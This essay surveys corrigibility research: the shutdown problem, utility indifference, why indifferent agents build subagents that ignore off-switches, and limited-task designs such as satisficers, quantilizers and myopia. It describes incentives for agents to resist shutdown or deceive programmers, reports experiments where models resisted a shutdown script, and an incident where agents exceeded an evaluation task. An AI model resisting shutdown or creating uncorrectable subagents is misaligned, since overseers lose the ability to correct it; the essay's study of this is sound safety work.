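# Limited scope and limited reasoning in corrigible AI agents and their subagents

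## What corrigibility asks of an agent and of the agents it creates

An AI agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, modification and shutdown by the people in charge of it, without resisting or manipulating them. An agent here is any system that chooses its actions by what it expects them to bring about. The people in charge are its principal, though many writers call them its operators or programmers. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) introduced the notion. It starts from the premise that programmers are unlikely to state a complicated goal correctly at the first attempt. They will need to stop the system and repair it, and a sufficiently capable system could interfere.

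A subagent is an agent that another agent creates or runs to do part of its work, such as the control software that a construction robot writes for its cranes. A successor replaces the agent that created it, and may be a modified version of the same system. Correcting an agent achieves little if its subagents keep acting as before, so Soares and colleagues require, among other things, that a corrigible agent create new agents only if those are corrigible too. Several later proposals try to make corrigibility easier by giving an agent only small tasks, or by limiting how much it thinks and what it thinks about. It is an open question whether an agent under such limits can still make sure that its subagents accept correction.

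### Why most goals give a reason to resist

The formal arguments describe an agent by a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent calculates each action's expected utility by multiplying each outcome's number by the probability of that outcome given the action, then adding the results. It takes the action with the highest expected utility. Saying that such an agent "wants" something is shorthand for this calculation.

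Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes, and it expects to make 1,000 by evening if it keeps running but 400 if its operators switch it off at noon. If blocking the switch means making ten fewer paperclips, the agent still makes more by blocking it. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online reference work on alignment, explains that the agent needs no separate goal of survival to reach this conclusion, because being off means fewer paperclips. The same reasoning applies to changes of goal. If the agent maximises $U$ and discovers that its programmers meant it to maximise something else, $U^*$, the discovery gives it a reason to hide the difference but no reason to let them install $U^*$, because a future spent on $U^*$ scores badly by $U$.

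Simple remedies tend to fail. Programmers could add a routine that halts the system on command, but an agent that can edit its own code and still plans to maximize paperclips will have reason to delete the routine, because doing so leads to more paperclips. They could also subtract utility for deceiving people, blocking the shutdown button or building agents without one. Soares and colleagues object that the motive to deceive survives the penalty, and that the agent will search for exotic ways of influencing the programmers that the wording of the penalty does not cover. Making the agent uncertain about the right goal does not solve the problem either. An agent that aims at human satisfaction, whatever that turns out to be, might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Soares and colleagues wanted a design in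 which the motive to resist never arises.

The scope of the argument is disputed. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have many goals at once. Staying switched on may serve one goal and harm another, such as respecting people's preferences, so we can't draw a conclusion about the agent's goals as a whole without knowing what they are and how the agent weighs them. Thorstad is concerned with cases where an agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe, and he finds the gap in the argument wider there because a catastrophe would wreck many of the goals an agent might have.

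Experiments have not closed the gap. In the study that Thorstad examines most closely, by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), thirteen leading models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When a prompt told the models to comply, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to shut down. Thorstad considers these results weak evidence about catastrophes, which seems right, since nothing in the task was harmful. They are somewhat better evidence that an unfinished task can be enough to make a system resist shutdown, at least when its instructions are ambiguous.

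### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues reduce corrigibility to a single case, a button that shuts the agent off. Shutdown is the crudest form of correction, and a model of it is simple enough to calculate with. They did not expect anyone to build such buttons into real systems.

The model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, $a_1$. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, $o$, which tells it whether they pressed. Then it takes a last action, $a_2$. The programmers supply two utility functions. The normal one, $U_N$, is their first stab at writing down what they want, and they do not trust it. The other, $U_S$, rewards a safe shutdown. The problem is to combine them into one function $U$ so that an agent maximising $U$ meets five requirements:

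1. It shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands as well.
5. Otherwise, it maximises $U_N$.

The authors knew of no function that meets all five.

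Requirement 4 is much broader than the others, which concern one agent and its shutdown button. It extends to everything the agent writes, launches or turns itself into. An agent that halts on command fully satisfies requirement 1, even if it leaves behind other machines that do not halt.

Later writers have often set the subagent requirement aside. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley defines the task as designing agents that shut down when a button is pressed, don't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He notes that the 2015 notion of corrigibility requires more, including that agents repair the button and maintain good behaviour in new subagents. Thorstad narrows the problem similarly. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), by contrast, keeps the clause on subagents and successors in its restatement.

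Even the narrow version of corrigibility is hard to achieve. Thornley proves that, under innocuous-looking conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers the button pressed will reliably try to cause a press. He argues that any agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up now to control the button later.

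### Utility indifference

The obvious way to combine the two functions is to score outcomes by $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and by $U_S$ if somebody does. Unless the rewards are balanced, this gives the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. If a clean shutdown earns too little, the agent will sacrifice some utility to prevent the programmers from pressing the button. If it earns too much, the agent will sacrifice utility to get itself switched off, and since programmers press the button when something alarms them, the surest method may be to do something alarming. Soares and colleagues prove both results. Setting the reward by hand at exactly the right level would help only until the agent's prospects changed. If the agent won the lottery, for example, it would have a new reason to avoid shutdown.

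Armstrong had proposed in 2010 to avoid this by compensating the agent for the change, with an amount that adjusts as its prospects change. His *Proper value learning through indifference* illustrates the idea by asking what compensation Gandhi should require for becoming a mass murderer. He neither gains nor loses if the compensation equals the difference, by his present values, between the expected effects of Gandhi as he is and those of Gandhi as a murderer. In *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, Armstrong (2017) observed that all results of this family reduce to one such compensation, the difference between two expected values.

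In the three-step model the proposal looks like this:

$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if there is no press}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if there is a press}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1)=E[U_N\mid \text{no press};\,a_1]-E[U_S\mid \text{press};\,a_1]$$

Here $E$ is the expected value given the agent's first action and whatever follows the bar. The compensating term $f$ adds the normal utility the agent could have expected without a press, which removes its reason to prevent one. It also subtracts the shutdown utility the agent expects after a press, which removes its reason to cause one. Since $f$ depends only on the first action, it doesn't affect which last action the agent chooses. After a press, the agent maximizes $U_S$ by shutting down.

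What does such an agent do before anyone touches the button? In the branch with a press, its expected utility is

$$E[U_S\mid \text{press};\,a_1]+f(a_1)=E[U_N\mid \text{no press};\,a_1],$$

because the two $U_S$ terms cancel. In the branch without a press it is $E[U_N\mid \text{no press};\,a_1]$ by definition. Averaging two equal numbers gives the same number whatever the odds, so overall

$$E[U;\,a_1]=E[U_N\mid \text{no press};\,a_1].$$

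The indifferent agent therefore simply maximises expected normal utility, given that nobody presses the button. The method succeeds in removing the probability of a press from the agent's objective, so the agent will not sacrifice any of this expected utility to change that probability. But the method also removes $U_S$ from the objective.

One defect comes from the condition "given that nobody presses". Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. An agent that builds an arm to press the button whenever the coin lands tails expects 10, because the button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates requirement 3. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news" and think a different way of handling hypotheticals might fix it.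 They are less hopeful about what the loss of $U_S$ does to subagents.

### The helper that ignores the button

Suppose an indifferent agent can build one of two helpers for a job. One obeys the shutdown button, but the extra wiring and testing reduce the job's yield to 9 units of normal utility. The other ignores the button and yields 10. Suppose also that $U_S$ assigns 0 to a complete stop after a press and −1,000 to a helper that keeps running.

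| | Helper that obeys | Helper that ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility without a press | 9 | 10 |
| Shutdown utility after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensating term | 9 − 0 = 9 | 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010 |
| Total after a press | 0 + 9 = 9 | −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 |
| Expected utility, at any chance of a press | 9 | 10 |

The agent builds the helper that ignores the button, and would do so even if the button were almost certain to be pressed. A worse disaster would not change its choice, because the compensation would grow by the same amount.

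Without the compensating term, the agent builds the obedient helper as soon as it puts the chance of a press above one in 1,001. But it also has a reason to guard the button, since a press lowers its utility from 9 to 0. The compensating term removes both the agent's reason to tamper with the button and its reason to care whether its helper obeys. The indifferent agent would choose the obedient design if that design took fewer resources to build, but it won't use extra resources to make its helper obey.

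Soares and colleagues describe the same failure in general form. Their example is an agent that starts a construction project and writes new software to control the heavy machinery. It could design the software to stop the machines safely on command, but it won't if the computing power or time required would lower its normal utility at all. They prove that the indifferent agent chooses one action over another if the first is better by ε in normal utility and worse by δ in shutdown utility, however small ε and however large δ. With the two helpers, ε is 1 and δ is 1,000. The result is the same when the agent rewrites itself. Arbital concludes that a self-modifying agent will not keep its own shutdown function, because the expected compensation offsets the damage of removing it.

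A pure maximiser of $U_N$ would take the 10, so an agent that behaves exactly like one until someone presses the button must take it too. A better formula could not avoid this while keeping everything else, because requirements 4 and 5 conflict. Soares and colleagues ask how much time and effort an agent should put into keeping its shutdown behaviour intact, and they leave the question open. Unlimited effort would be a bad answer, because the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

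A cruder form of indifference has the same problem. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a system whose reward for shutting down equals the reward it would expect on reaching the point where the button takes effect. The system accepts shutdown if avoiding that point would slightly reduce its reward. But if it can gain even slightly by using the button's hardware for something else, it has a reason to dismantle the button or turn itself into an agent without one.

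### Armstrong's analysis

It is less clear whether indifference itself is to blame or only this way of formalizing it. Soares and colleagues remark that Armstrong's own version avoids the failure with subagents, though its agents act as if they had false beliefs and take bad gambles. Armstrong claims less for it. The agent in his *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) follows one utility function until a signal replaces it with another, and compensating rewards at the moment of change make it indifferent to the replacement. He grants that the agent might not preserve the machinery that updates its values, or might create subagents without that machinery, and he suggests that a small tweak could help. But he also says that the agent will give up anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug". If so, expecting a small tweak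 to help looks optimistic, because a subagent's obedience is one of the things that matter only later.

Armstrong returned to the subject in *Corrigibility thoughts I*, where he states that indifferent agents do not create corrigible subagents. His main point there is that it may be impossible to define a subagent. For example, suppose a paperclip maximiser has operators who may later turn it into a staple maximiser. It can buy shares in a paperclip company on terms that forbid it to sell, or buy shares that it can later sell to invest in a staple company. It can also hand its investments to a subagent, which is either a fixed paperclip maximiser or a corrigible agent that will switch to staples on request. Buying the locked shares has the same effect as creating the fixed subagent. In most toy models, a choice between subagents can be replaced in this way with a choice between ordinary actions,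 and Armstrong concludes that requirement 4 must really be about keeping future decisions flexible.

Flexibility alone is not enough. Armstrong adds an option that lets the agent switch to staples later but destroys most of the world. This option scores 101 for paperclips, compared with 100 for the harmless flexible option. For staples, it scores −999,000 at best, while the harmless option can reach 100. An agent that cares only about paperclips and flexibility may choose the destructive option. To rule it out, the agent has to give some weight from the beginning to staples and to every other goal its operators might choose for it. An indifferent agent gives those goals no weight until the change comes. Armstrong warns that the boundaries of his model are very unclear, so the example is a reason to distrust simple readings of requirement 4 but does not prove that nothing can satisfy it.

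Designers can work with a partial definition in the meantime. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) uses the term secondary agents for an agent's subagents, its successors and whatever those create in turn. It does not try to fully define which actions create an agent, but for the near term it suggests including those that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This definition would catch the most obvious cases but miss the locked shares.

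Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that indifference can meet every requirement on the 2015 list, including the one on subagents, if the design is modified and a penalty term is added. It claims that this design also meets a sixth requirement, that the shutdown actually succeeds. The argument depends on three formal conditions, physical precautions in building the agent, and a world that happens to suit the agent's incentive to avoid the penalty. Holtman also reads requirement 5 loosely enough to let the penalty shift the agent's behaviour slightly away from its normal goal. Some concession of this kind is to be expected, because requirements 4 and 5 conflict.

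### Limited scope and limited reasoning

All of these results concern agents that search every option open to them for the best one. A more restricted agent might be easier to correct, because it would not need a reason to reject options it never considers. Soares and colleagues observe that simple, weak agents are straightforward to equip with an off-switch. The problem becomes harder when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, manipulating the programmers or building machines that have no off-switch.

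Limited scope means bounds on the time, space, effort and effects that a task or plan may cover. For example, a helper has limited scope if it may move earth only on one building site, with one excavator, until Friday. Limited reasoning means bounds on how much an agent thinks, how hard it searches or which subjects it thinks about. A helper has limited reasoning if it settles for the first workable digging plan, or if it has a detailed model of the soil but no model of the people on the site.

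A narrow task does not by itself keep the search for a solution narrow. Soares and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bird and Layzell (2002) used a genetic algorithm, a method that breeds designs by variation and selection, to produce an oscillator. One design used the tracks of the circuit board as a radio and picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. The task was very small, but nothing confined the search to the circuit. Conversely, an agent with a broad task may reason very little about it.

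Both kinds of limit make requirement 4 harder to meet. To choose the helper worth 9 over the helper worth 10, an agent has to work out what each would do if someone tried to stop it, and whether either could come to resist. It also has to know what counts as stopping, which Soares and colleagues show is far from obvious. Machinery that lets go of its load at once may endanger people nearby, while taking down a half-finished building could keep parts of the system running for days. The agent may have to check whether it is about to pass on an error in its own design. These are much the same alignment questions that its designers faced, and answering them requires reasoning about the operators' intentions and the agent's own flaws, which are among the subjects a narrow agent was supposed to leave alone. So the limits that would make an agent easier to correct seem to take away the understanding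 it needs to make other agents correctable. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, holds that a corrigible agent cannot do without that understanding. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* keeps the requirement about subagents and tries to meet it by penalizing the creation of agents that are not themselves corrigible, but its model takes as known which actions create such agents.

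## Yudkowsky's limited machine: bounded tasks, plans and effort

In 2015 and 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, described a kind of machine that would need far less freedom than the maximisers in that paper. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* sets out the idea. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can handle most kinds of intellectual work. A task-based AGI follows a series of human orders, each of which it can finish with limited effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own.

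Yudkowsky thinks a genie might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can ask its users what they meant, before and during a task. It needs only as much power as the task requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Describing how to cure cancer without killing the patients would be hard, but it may still be simpler than describing everything people value. He describes the gain as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A genie also adds the danger that its users, who have its power at their disposal for as long as they run it, may give in to the temptation to misuse it.

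In 2022 Yudkowsky developed the idea into a list of principles for a machine built in a hurry to do one task. The list appeared in a serial novel that he was writing online with a co-author. In the story, the experts of an imaginary civilisation think it unwise to build such a machine just in case, but they work out the theory beforehand so that they could build it quickly if they had to. Yudkowsky meant the list seriously. He had already written up several of its items in earnest, and before publishing the list he challenged readers to write a better one. The last and most ambitious item is the hard problem of corrigibility, which is to build an agent that understands corrigibility as one general idea and can derive its parts unaided. The experts in the story advise against attempting this in haste. The other principles are separate limits on what the machine thinks about and on its tasks,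 search and plans.

### A broom that fills a cauldron

Taskishness is the principle that a task should have bounds in space, in time, and in the knowledge and effort it takes. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* shows how easily a goal can look bounded without being so. In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Suppose that Mickey sets a deadline of 1 pm and that the broom maximises the expected value of this function:

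$$U=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by 1 pm}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The broom's goal concerns only one cauldron and one morning, and no outcome scores higher than 1, but the broom still floods the workshop. Its expected utility equals the probability that the cauldron is full, which never reaches 1 because the broom's cameras may be faulty or its memory corrupt. If the broom puts the probability at 0.999 after pouring in enough water, one more bucket might raise it to 0.9991. Some further effort can always raise the probability, so the broom works as hard as it can.

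Arbital suggests keeping the utility function and changing the decision rule. The broom may carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, and no such plan counts as better than another. An agent that accepts any option that is good enough is called a satisficer. The broom can now fill the cauldron and stop, but it doesn't have to. A plan that floods the workshop also meets the threshold, and so does one that fills the cauldron and destroys the world after 1 pm.

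The rule also doesn't make the broom safe to switch off. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Mickey will switch it off before the cauldron is full. A plan that leaves this chance as it is can't score above 0.9, so the only acceptable plans are those that make Mickey less likely to press the switch. If the chance is 1 per cent, plans that leave the switch alone can be acceptable, but so can plans that guard it. Counting a commanded stop as success would bring back the other half of the shutdown problem, because provoking Mickey into pressing the switch would become an acceptable way to finish the job.

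The same bounds have to hold inside the machine. A broom with a modest goal might still contain a routine that keeps improving its use of memory, with no natural stopping point. Yudkowsky therefore wants a machine with "for" loops, which repeat an instruction a set number of times, and no "while" loops, which repeat it as long as some condition holds. A limit of ten buckets ensures that the broom stops pouring, whereas it may pour forever if it continues while it has any doubt about the water level. If the machine needs examples of something, it finds ten instead of trying to list them all. If it needs a strategy, it thinks until it has one or five minutes have passed.

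Harms objects that some legitimate tasks have no end. People might order a machine to guard a tomb indefinitely, and he sees nothing wrong with that as long as some other process keeps the machine's side effects small. He also regards staying corrigible to one's principal as an unbounded task. A defender of taskishness could divide the watch into shifts and have someone renew the order every morning. The guard might still stand there for a hundred years, but only because a person decided each day that it should. This helps corrigibility, since a guard whose order lapses will stop without anyone having to shut it down. But the renewals take human attention, and the tomb is left unguarded if nobody comes to renew the order.

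Engineers may not know how to impose such limits on a general system. Arbital's *Limited AGI* describes the aim as not running a dangerous search at all, which is safer than running it and trying to ensure that it returns the right answer. But a general system's skills at thinking about cars and planes come from the same general machinery, not from separate handmade modules that engineers could build to different strengths. Extra resources and skill also help with almost any task, so designers would have to remove the incentive to acquire them in every part of the system's work.

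In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined an incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI agents had gone beyond a narrow evaluation task and attacked an outside company. The incident is evidence that narrow instructions alone are not a reliable way to limit what agents do, but it doesn't test taskishness, which would also have to govern how the agents searched.

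### Bounded utilities and probabilities

Expected utility multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, so a very unlikely event can decide what an agent does if the stakes are large enough. Suppose the broom scores a full cauldron as 1 and the destruction of the kingdom as minus one trillion. Suppose it also assigns a probability of one in a billion to a hostile wizard destroying the kingdom unless the cauldron stays empty. The threat then contributes −1,000 to the expected utility of filling the cauldron, far outweighing the 1 for a full cauldron.

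Yudkowsky would confine utilities to the range from 0 to 1 and have the machine's ordinary results take up most of that range. The bound means that the wizard can change the broom's expected utility by at most one billionth. Ordinary results need to take up most of the range because otherwise a strange outcome could still score far above them. If an empty cauldron scores 0.500 and a full one 0.501, a reckless plan with a 1 per cent chance of some strange outcome that scores 1, and which otherwise leaves the cauldron empty, has an expected utility of 0.505, so it beats filling the cauldron. If empty and full score 0.05 and 0.95 instead, the same plan has an expected utility of only about 0.06.

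He would also set a floor of one in a million on the probabilities that the machine takes into account. If something less likely than that still seems to matter to a plan, the machine should report an error instead of planning around it. This might eventually stop the maximising broom, since the probability that its cameras are wrong would fall below the floor.

Harms accepts the bounds on utility but is much less convinced by a floor on probability. He would rather the agent be able to recognise a one-in-a-billion chance, and fall back on trusted habits, such as asking for help, when only a long shot would give it a good score. This looks like the better design if anyone can build it, but it needs more judgement from the agent than a fixed cut-off does.

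### Mild optimization

Mild optimization means looking for an adequate solution and stopping there. Yudkowsky applies this to every part of the machine, except on small formal problems that the designers know in advance, such as finding the shortest path across a fixed floor plan. He argues that a hard search for the highest score tends to end in an extreme plan, and that a plan that is extreme in one respect is often extreme in others. The fastest way to fill a cauldron may be a very high-pressure jet of water, which is more likely to break something than a bucket is. A companion principle, conservatism, favours an ordinary bucket over one designed specially for the job. Harms agrees with mild optimization and wonders whether conservatism adds anything to it.

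Other limits cannot replace a limit on effort, as Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains. If the broom is told to keep its side effects small but is otherwise a maximiser, it will push them towards zero with all its ability, and is then likely to exploit any flaw in how its designers measured them. A threshold such as 0.95 permits extreme plans as well as mild ones.

A threshold also fails to control what the agent creates. If the broom can conjure a second broom that maximises the chance of a full cauldron, doing so passes the threshold and may take less effort than carrying water. The broom may rewrite itself as a maximiser for the same reason. A satisficer can build another satisficer, but its goal doesn't require it to. This is a serious defect in an agent whose subagents have to stay correctable. Arbital argues that building a hard optimizer should not count as mild even when it takes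 little effort, while building a machine as mild as its maker perhaps could, but nobody has turned this into a general definition.

### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a precise form of mild optimization. Her quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, starts from a distribution of actions that the designers trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. If $q$ is 1, it imitates the person, and as $q$ shrinks, it behaves more like a maximiser that can choose only among actions the person might take.

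An apprentice might fill the cauldron by any of 10,000 equally likely plans. One plan floods the workshop and does 500 coins' worth of damage, while the others do none. The broom's utility function ranks this plan first because it leaves the least doubt that the cauldron is full. A quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 picks one of the top 100 plans at random, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing the flood.

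| Who chooses the plan | Chance of a flood | Expected damage in coins |
|---|---|---|
| The apprentice | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 |
| Quantilizer, $q$ = 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Quantilizer, $q$ = 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 5 |
| Maximiser | certain | 500 |

The general result needs one more step, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a lemma. A quantilizer $Q$ never chooses an action $a$ more than $1/q$ times as often as the trusted distribution $D$ does. Let $c(a)$ be the harm that the utility function leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Then

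$$E_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,E_D[c].$$

The expected harm is therefore at most 10 times the baseline for $q$ = 0.1 and 100 times for $q$ = 0.01. The designers don't need to know which plans are harmful, as long as the person they trust seldom chooses them.

The condition that $c$ is never negative matters because, if the utility function also leaves out benefits, a rare but very beneficial plan can make the apprentice's average good even though many of the ordinary plans do damage. A quantilizer may discard that plan and keep the damaging ones. Carey proves that when the omitted harms and benefits have no limit, quantilizers lose their guarantee and only plain imitation keeps one.

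Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forward but scored points for leaning forward. In another, a pinball player could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained only to raise the score exploited the difference in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than them at what the designer wanted. But the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation of human players in two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theory offers a guarantee. They clearly beat imitation only with the hopping robot, at $q$ = 0.01. The quantilizers were trained approximations based on a sample of human play, so the results don't refute the theory, but they give little reason to expect a large gain over imitation.

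Choosing the distribution is harder. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and how to estimate its expected error or decide on an acceptable risk. If the apprentice's plans carry a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 may raise it to one in 10,000. Arbital also questions how useful a quantilizer would be, since it would tend to fall short of good long-run results that ordinary means are very unlikely to produce.

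Designers could approximate a quantilizer by drawing 100 plans from a model that imitates the apprentice and carrying out the one with the highest score. No plan is then more than 100 times as likely to be carried out as it would be to come up in a single draw from the model. But the model may differ from the apprentice in the rare cases that matter. In a discussion hosted by Forethought, a research organisation, a proponent of risk-averse AI, a rival approach, describes training a quantilizer as an open problem.

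A quantilizer has a clear advantage over a satisficer in handling subagents. If the apprentice would conjure a maximising broom once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 does so at most once in 100, however well that broom would do the job. The quantilizer doesn't have to work out whether the second broom would obey a switch, which suits an agent with limited reasoning. But this protection depends on the trusted people rarely delegating this way. Many programmers now hand work to AI agents, and a distribution based on their habits would give delegation a high probability.

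### Cutting the work into stages

Yudkowsky's principle of myopia is to divide a job into short stages where possible, describe the end of each stage compactly, and assign each stage to a separate instance of the machine. No instance looks beyond the end of its own stage. For example, one broom fills a bucket at the well, a second carries it to the workshop and a third pours it out. The first broom's score depends only on the bucket at the well, so it has no reason to stop Mickey from switching off the third. Yudkowsky adds that whether this is feasible depends on what the designers are trying to do.

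Harms finds stage-by-stage myopia reasonable if it only means that an agent does what people ask without thinking much about what the result is for, though he notes that a useful agent often needs some context to avoid ruining things. If it means more than that, he is not convinced that it belongs on the list of corrigibility principles. A corrigible agent in his sense also focuses on nearby and immediate effects, but people can direct it to look further.

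A lack of context could do harm. The first broom might wreck the well while filling its bucket, because the description of its stage mentions only a full bucket. The designers could add the state of the well, and then the next thing they had forgotten, but the description would soon stop being compact.

Stages that are safe one at a time may also be unsafe together. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, suppose a flood occurs only if the brooms at three successive stages each make a particular unusual choice. With $q$ = 0.01, each choice can become 100 times as likely as it would be with the apprentice, so the combination can become $100^3$, or a million, times as likely. To keep the overall factor at 100 over ten such stages, the designers would have to set $q$ at about 0.63 for each, so that each broom discards only the lowest-ranked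 37 per cent of the apprentice's plans. If each stage can only do its own separate damage, the factor stays at 100. A single quantilizer could choose the whole ten-stage plan at once and keep the original bound, but it would have to look across all the stages, which a myopic agent can't do.

Somebody also has to decide what the stages are. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a related point in the discussion below Arbital's article on task-directed AGI. He argued that relying on people for every medium- or long-term decision, as a genie must, would quickly become impractical. If people need AI systems to help them make those decisions, and those systems need human decisions in turn, the effort can grow exponentially. Christiano preferred a system that predicts what instructions people would give.

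Yudkowsky replied that full and correct predictions of people are probably much harder to get. He thought it was plausibly a lot easier to have a cautious genie make a burrito than to build one that could also predict what people would think of the long-term social effects of AI burrito-making. That may be true for a task as small as making a burrito, but a large project needs a long-term plan. People may become the bottleneck if they make the plan themselves, while a machine that makes it has to reason about the whole project, without the limits that apply to the separate stages.

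### Off-switches in machines and plans

Myopia has a further weakness when an agent creates helpers. A broom that ignores everything after its own stage has no reason to care whether anyone can stop its helper tomorrow. The short-sighted agents in Armstrong's model have the same defect. A separate principle on Yudkowsky's list covers this case. It requires the machine to let people switch it off and to build off-switches into all its designs and strategies. People should be able to abort these one at a time or all together, with little further effect on the world.

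In Arbital's retelling of the broom story, Mickey tries to destroy the broom, but it repairs itself and starts building subagents that keep pouring. Under Yudkowsky's principle, each subagent would also have a switch, as would any other cauldron-filling process the broom set up.

Yudkowsky's principle covers more than the subagent requirement of 2015, because it applies to plans as well as agents. This helps with Armstrong's doubt about whether anyone can define a subagent. Buying the locked shares may not create a subagent, but it is a plan that nobody can abort. A broom that diverts a stream into the workshop would have to install a gate, whether or not the stream counts as an agent.

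The principle doesn't explain how to build such a machine. The experts in the story consider an off-switch for a single machine a solved and trivial problem, but in reality Soares and colleagues had found no solution.

Limiting a subagent's tasks could provide a fallback if its switch fails. Arbital suggests that an agent would want to build in such limits as a precaution when its subagent is imperfectly aligned. If the broom allows each helper only ten buckets and forbids it to make helpers of its own, a helper with a broken switch can pour at most ten buckets too many.

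The machine would still have to decide what each switch should do, and it is unclear what counts as stopping when a stream has been diverted or a building is half finished. To choose well, the machine needs some idea of what Mickey would want to achieve by pressing the switch, but another principle on the list forbids it to model other minds in enough detail to predict them accurately.

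## Limits on what an agent may think about

Under the principle Yudkowsky calls behaviorism, a machine may not model other minds in detail, but it may still learn how people tend to act. Other items on his list keep subjects separate inside the machine or handle questions about safety outside its search for plans. Readers who took up his challenge suggested a penalty on thinking and a test of what else a machine could learn. All of these proposals would restrict the machine's thinking as well as its task.

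### Other minds

Yudkowsky's main worry is blackmail by minds that the machine has only imagined. Suppose the broom considers that it may be in a simulation run by hostile aliens who foresaw that somebody would build such brooms. The aliens will give it the worst possible score unless it fills the cauldron in a way that influences Mickey as they wish. The broom might reason that it is probably simulated, since there is only one real broom and a great many simulated ones, and that it should therefore obey. This can do harm even if the aliens don't exist, because the broom only has to model them well enough to work out what they would demand.

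Bounded utilities should weaken the threat, and Yudkowsky expects several of his other principles to block it too, but he prefers a machine that never starts that line of thought. He has two further reasons. To accurately model a mind that resists correction, the machine would have to reproduce that mind's incorrigible reasoning, some of which might influence its own plans. A sufficiently detailed model might also be conscious, so the machine could harm someone just by thinking.

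Harms agrees that an AI shouldn't build rich models of its adversaries, but he thinks a ban on modelling any mind goes much too far. He doubts that a system that deals with people every day could comply, since even describing an animal as looking for food attributes a state of mind to it. He also thinks an agent can't be corrigible if it can't represent its principal's wish to repair it. Yudkowsky's wording is slightly less strict than a total ban, since he expects the machine to have some model of its operators and only hopes that the model is behavioristic. A broom could learn to put down the bucket when Mickey shouts, without modelling why he shouts. But it couldn't work out from this habit how to design a new kind of helper that Mickey could also stop.

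A contributor to Yudkowsky's *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022) proposed a compromise in which the agent still models people, but its plans can't rely on exact predictions of them. A separate component finds the parts of the model that probably represent people. The agent evaluates each plan twice, the second time with random noise added to what those people do, and discards any plan that fails with the noise. If the broom plans to trick Mickey into leaving so that it can pour without interruption, the plan fails once his reactions are random. But a plan to lock him in the cellar works whatever he does, so it passes. The test may also reject a plan to ask Mickey's permission, because a random answer will sometimes be no.

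### Keeping subjects apart

Domaining means keeping an agent's thinking within the subjects its task needs, and keeping those subjects apart. Yudkowsky believes that many threats come from reasoning that crosses from one subject to another. In his example, a machine working out how to build a molecular manipulator shouldn't be reasoning about its operators at the same time. Similarly, a broom choosing a route to the well needs to know about stairs and puddles, but not about Mickey's naps. Neither subject is dangerous alone, but a broom that combines them may conclude that the best route is the one where Mickey can't interrupt it.

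A companion principle, whitelisting, says that designers should list what the machine may think about instead of what it may not. Designers who forbid the subject of Mickey's naps may forget to forbid his habit of reading by the window as well. If they instead list the permitted subjects and leave out rain barrels, the broom gets stuck when the well runs dry, but that failure is much easier to repair. Harms likes whitelisting as a rule of thumb but doubts that every boundary inside a machine should work this way.

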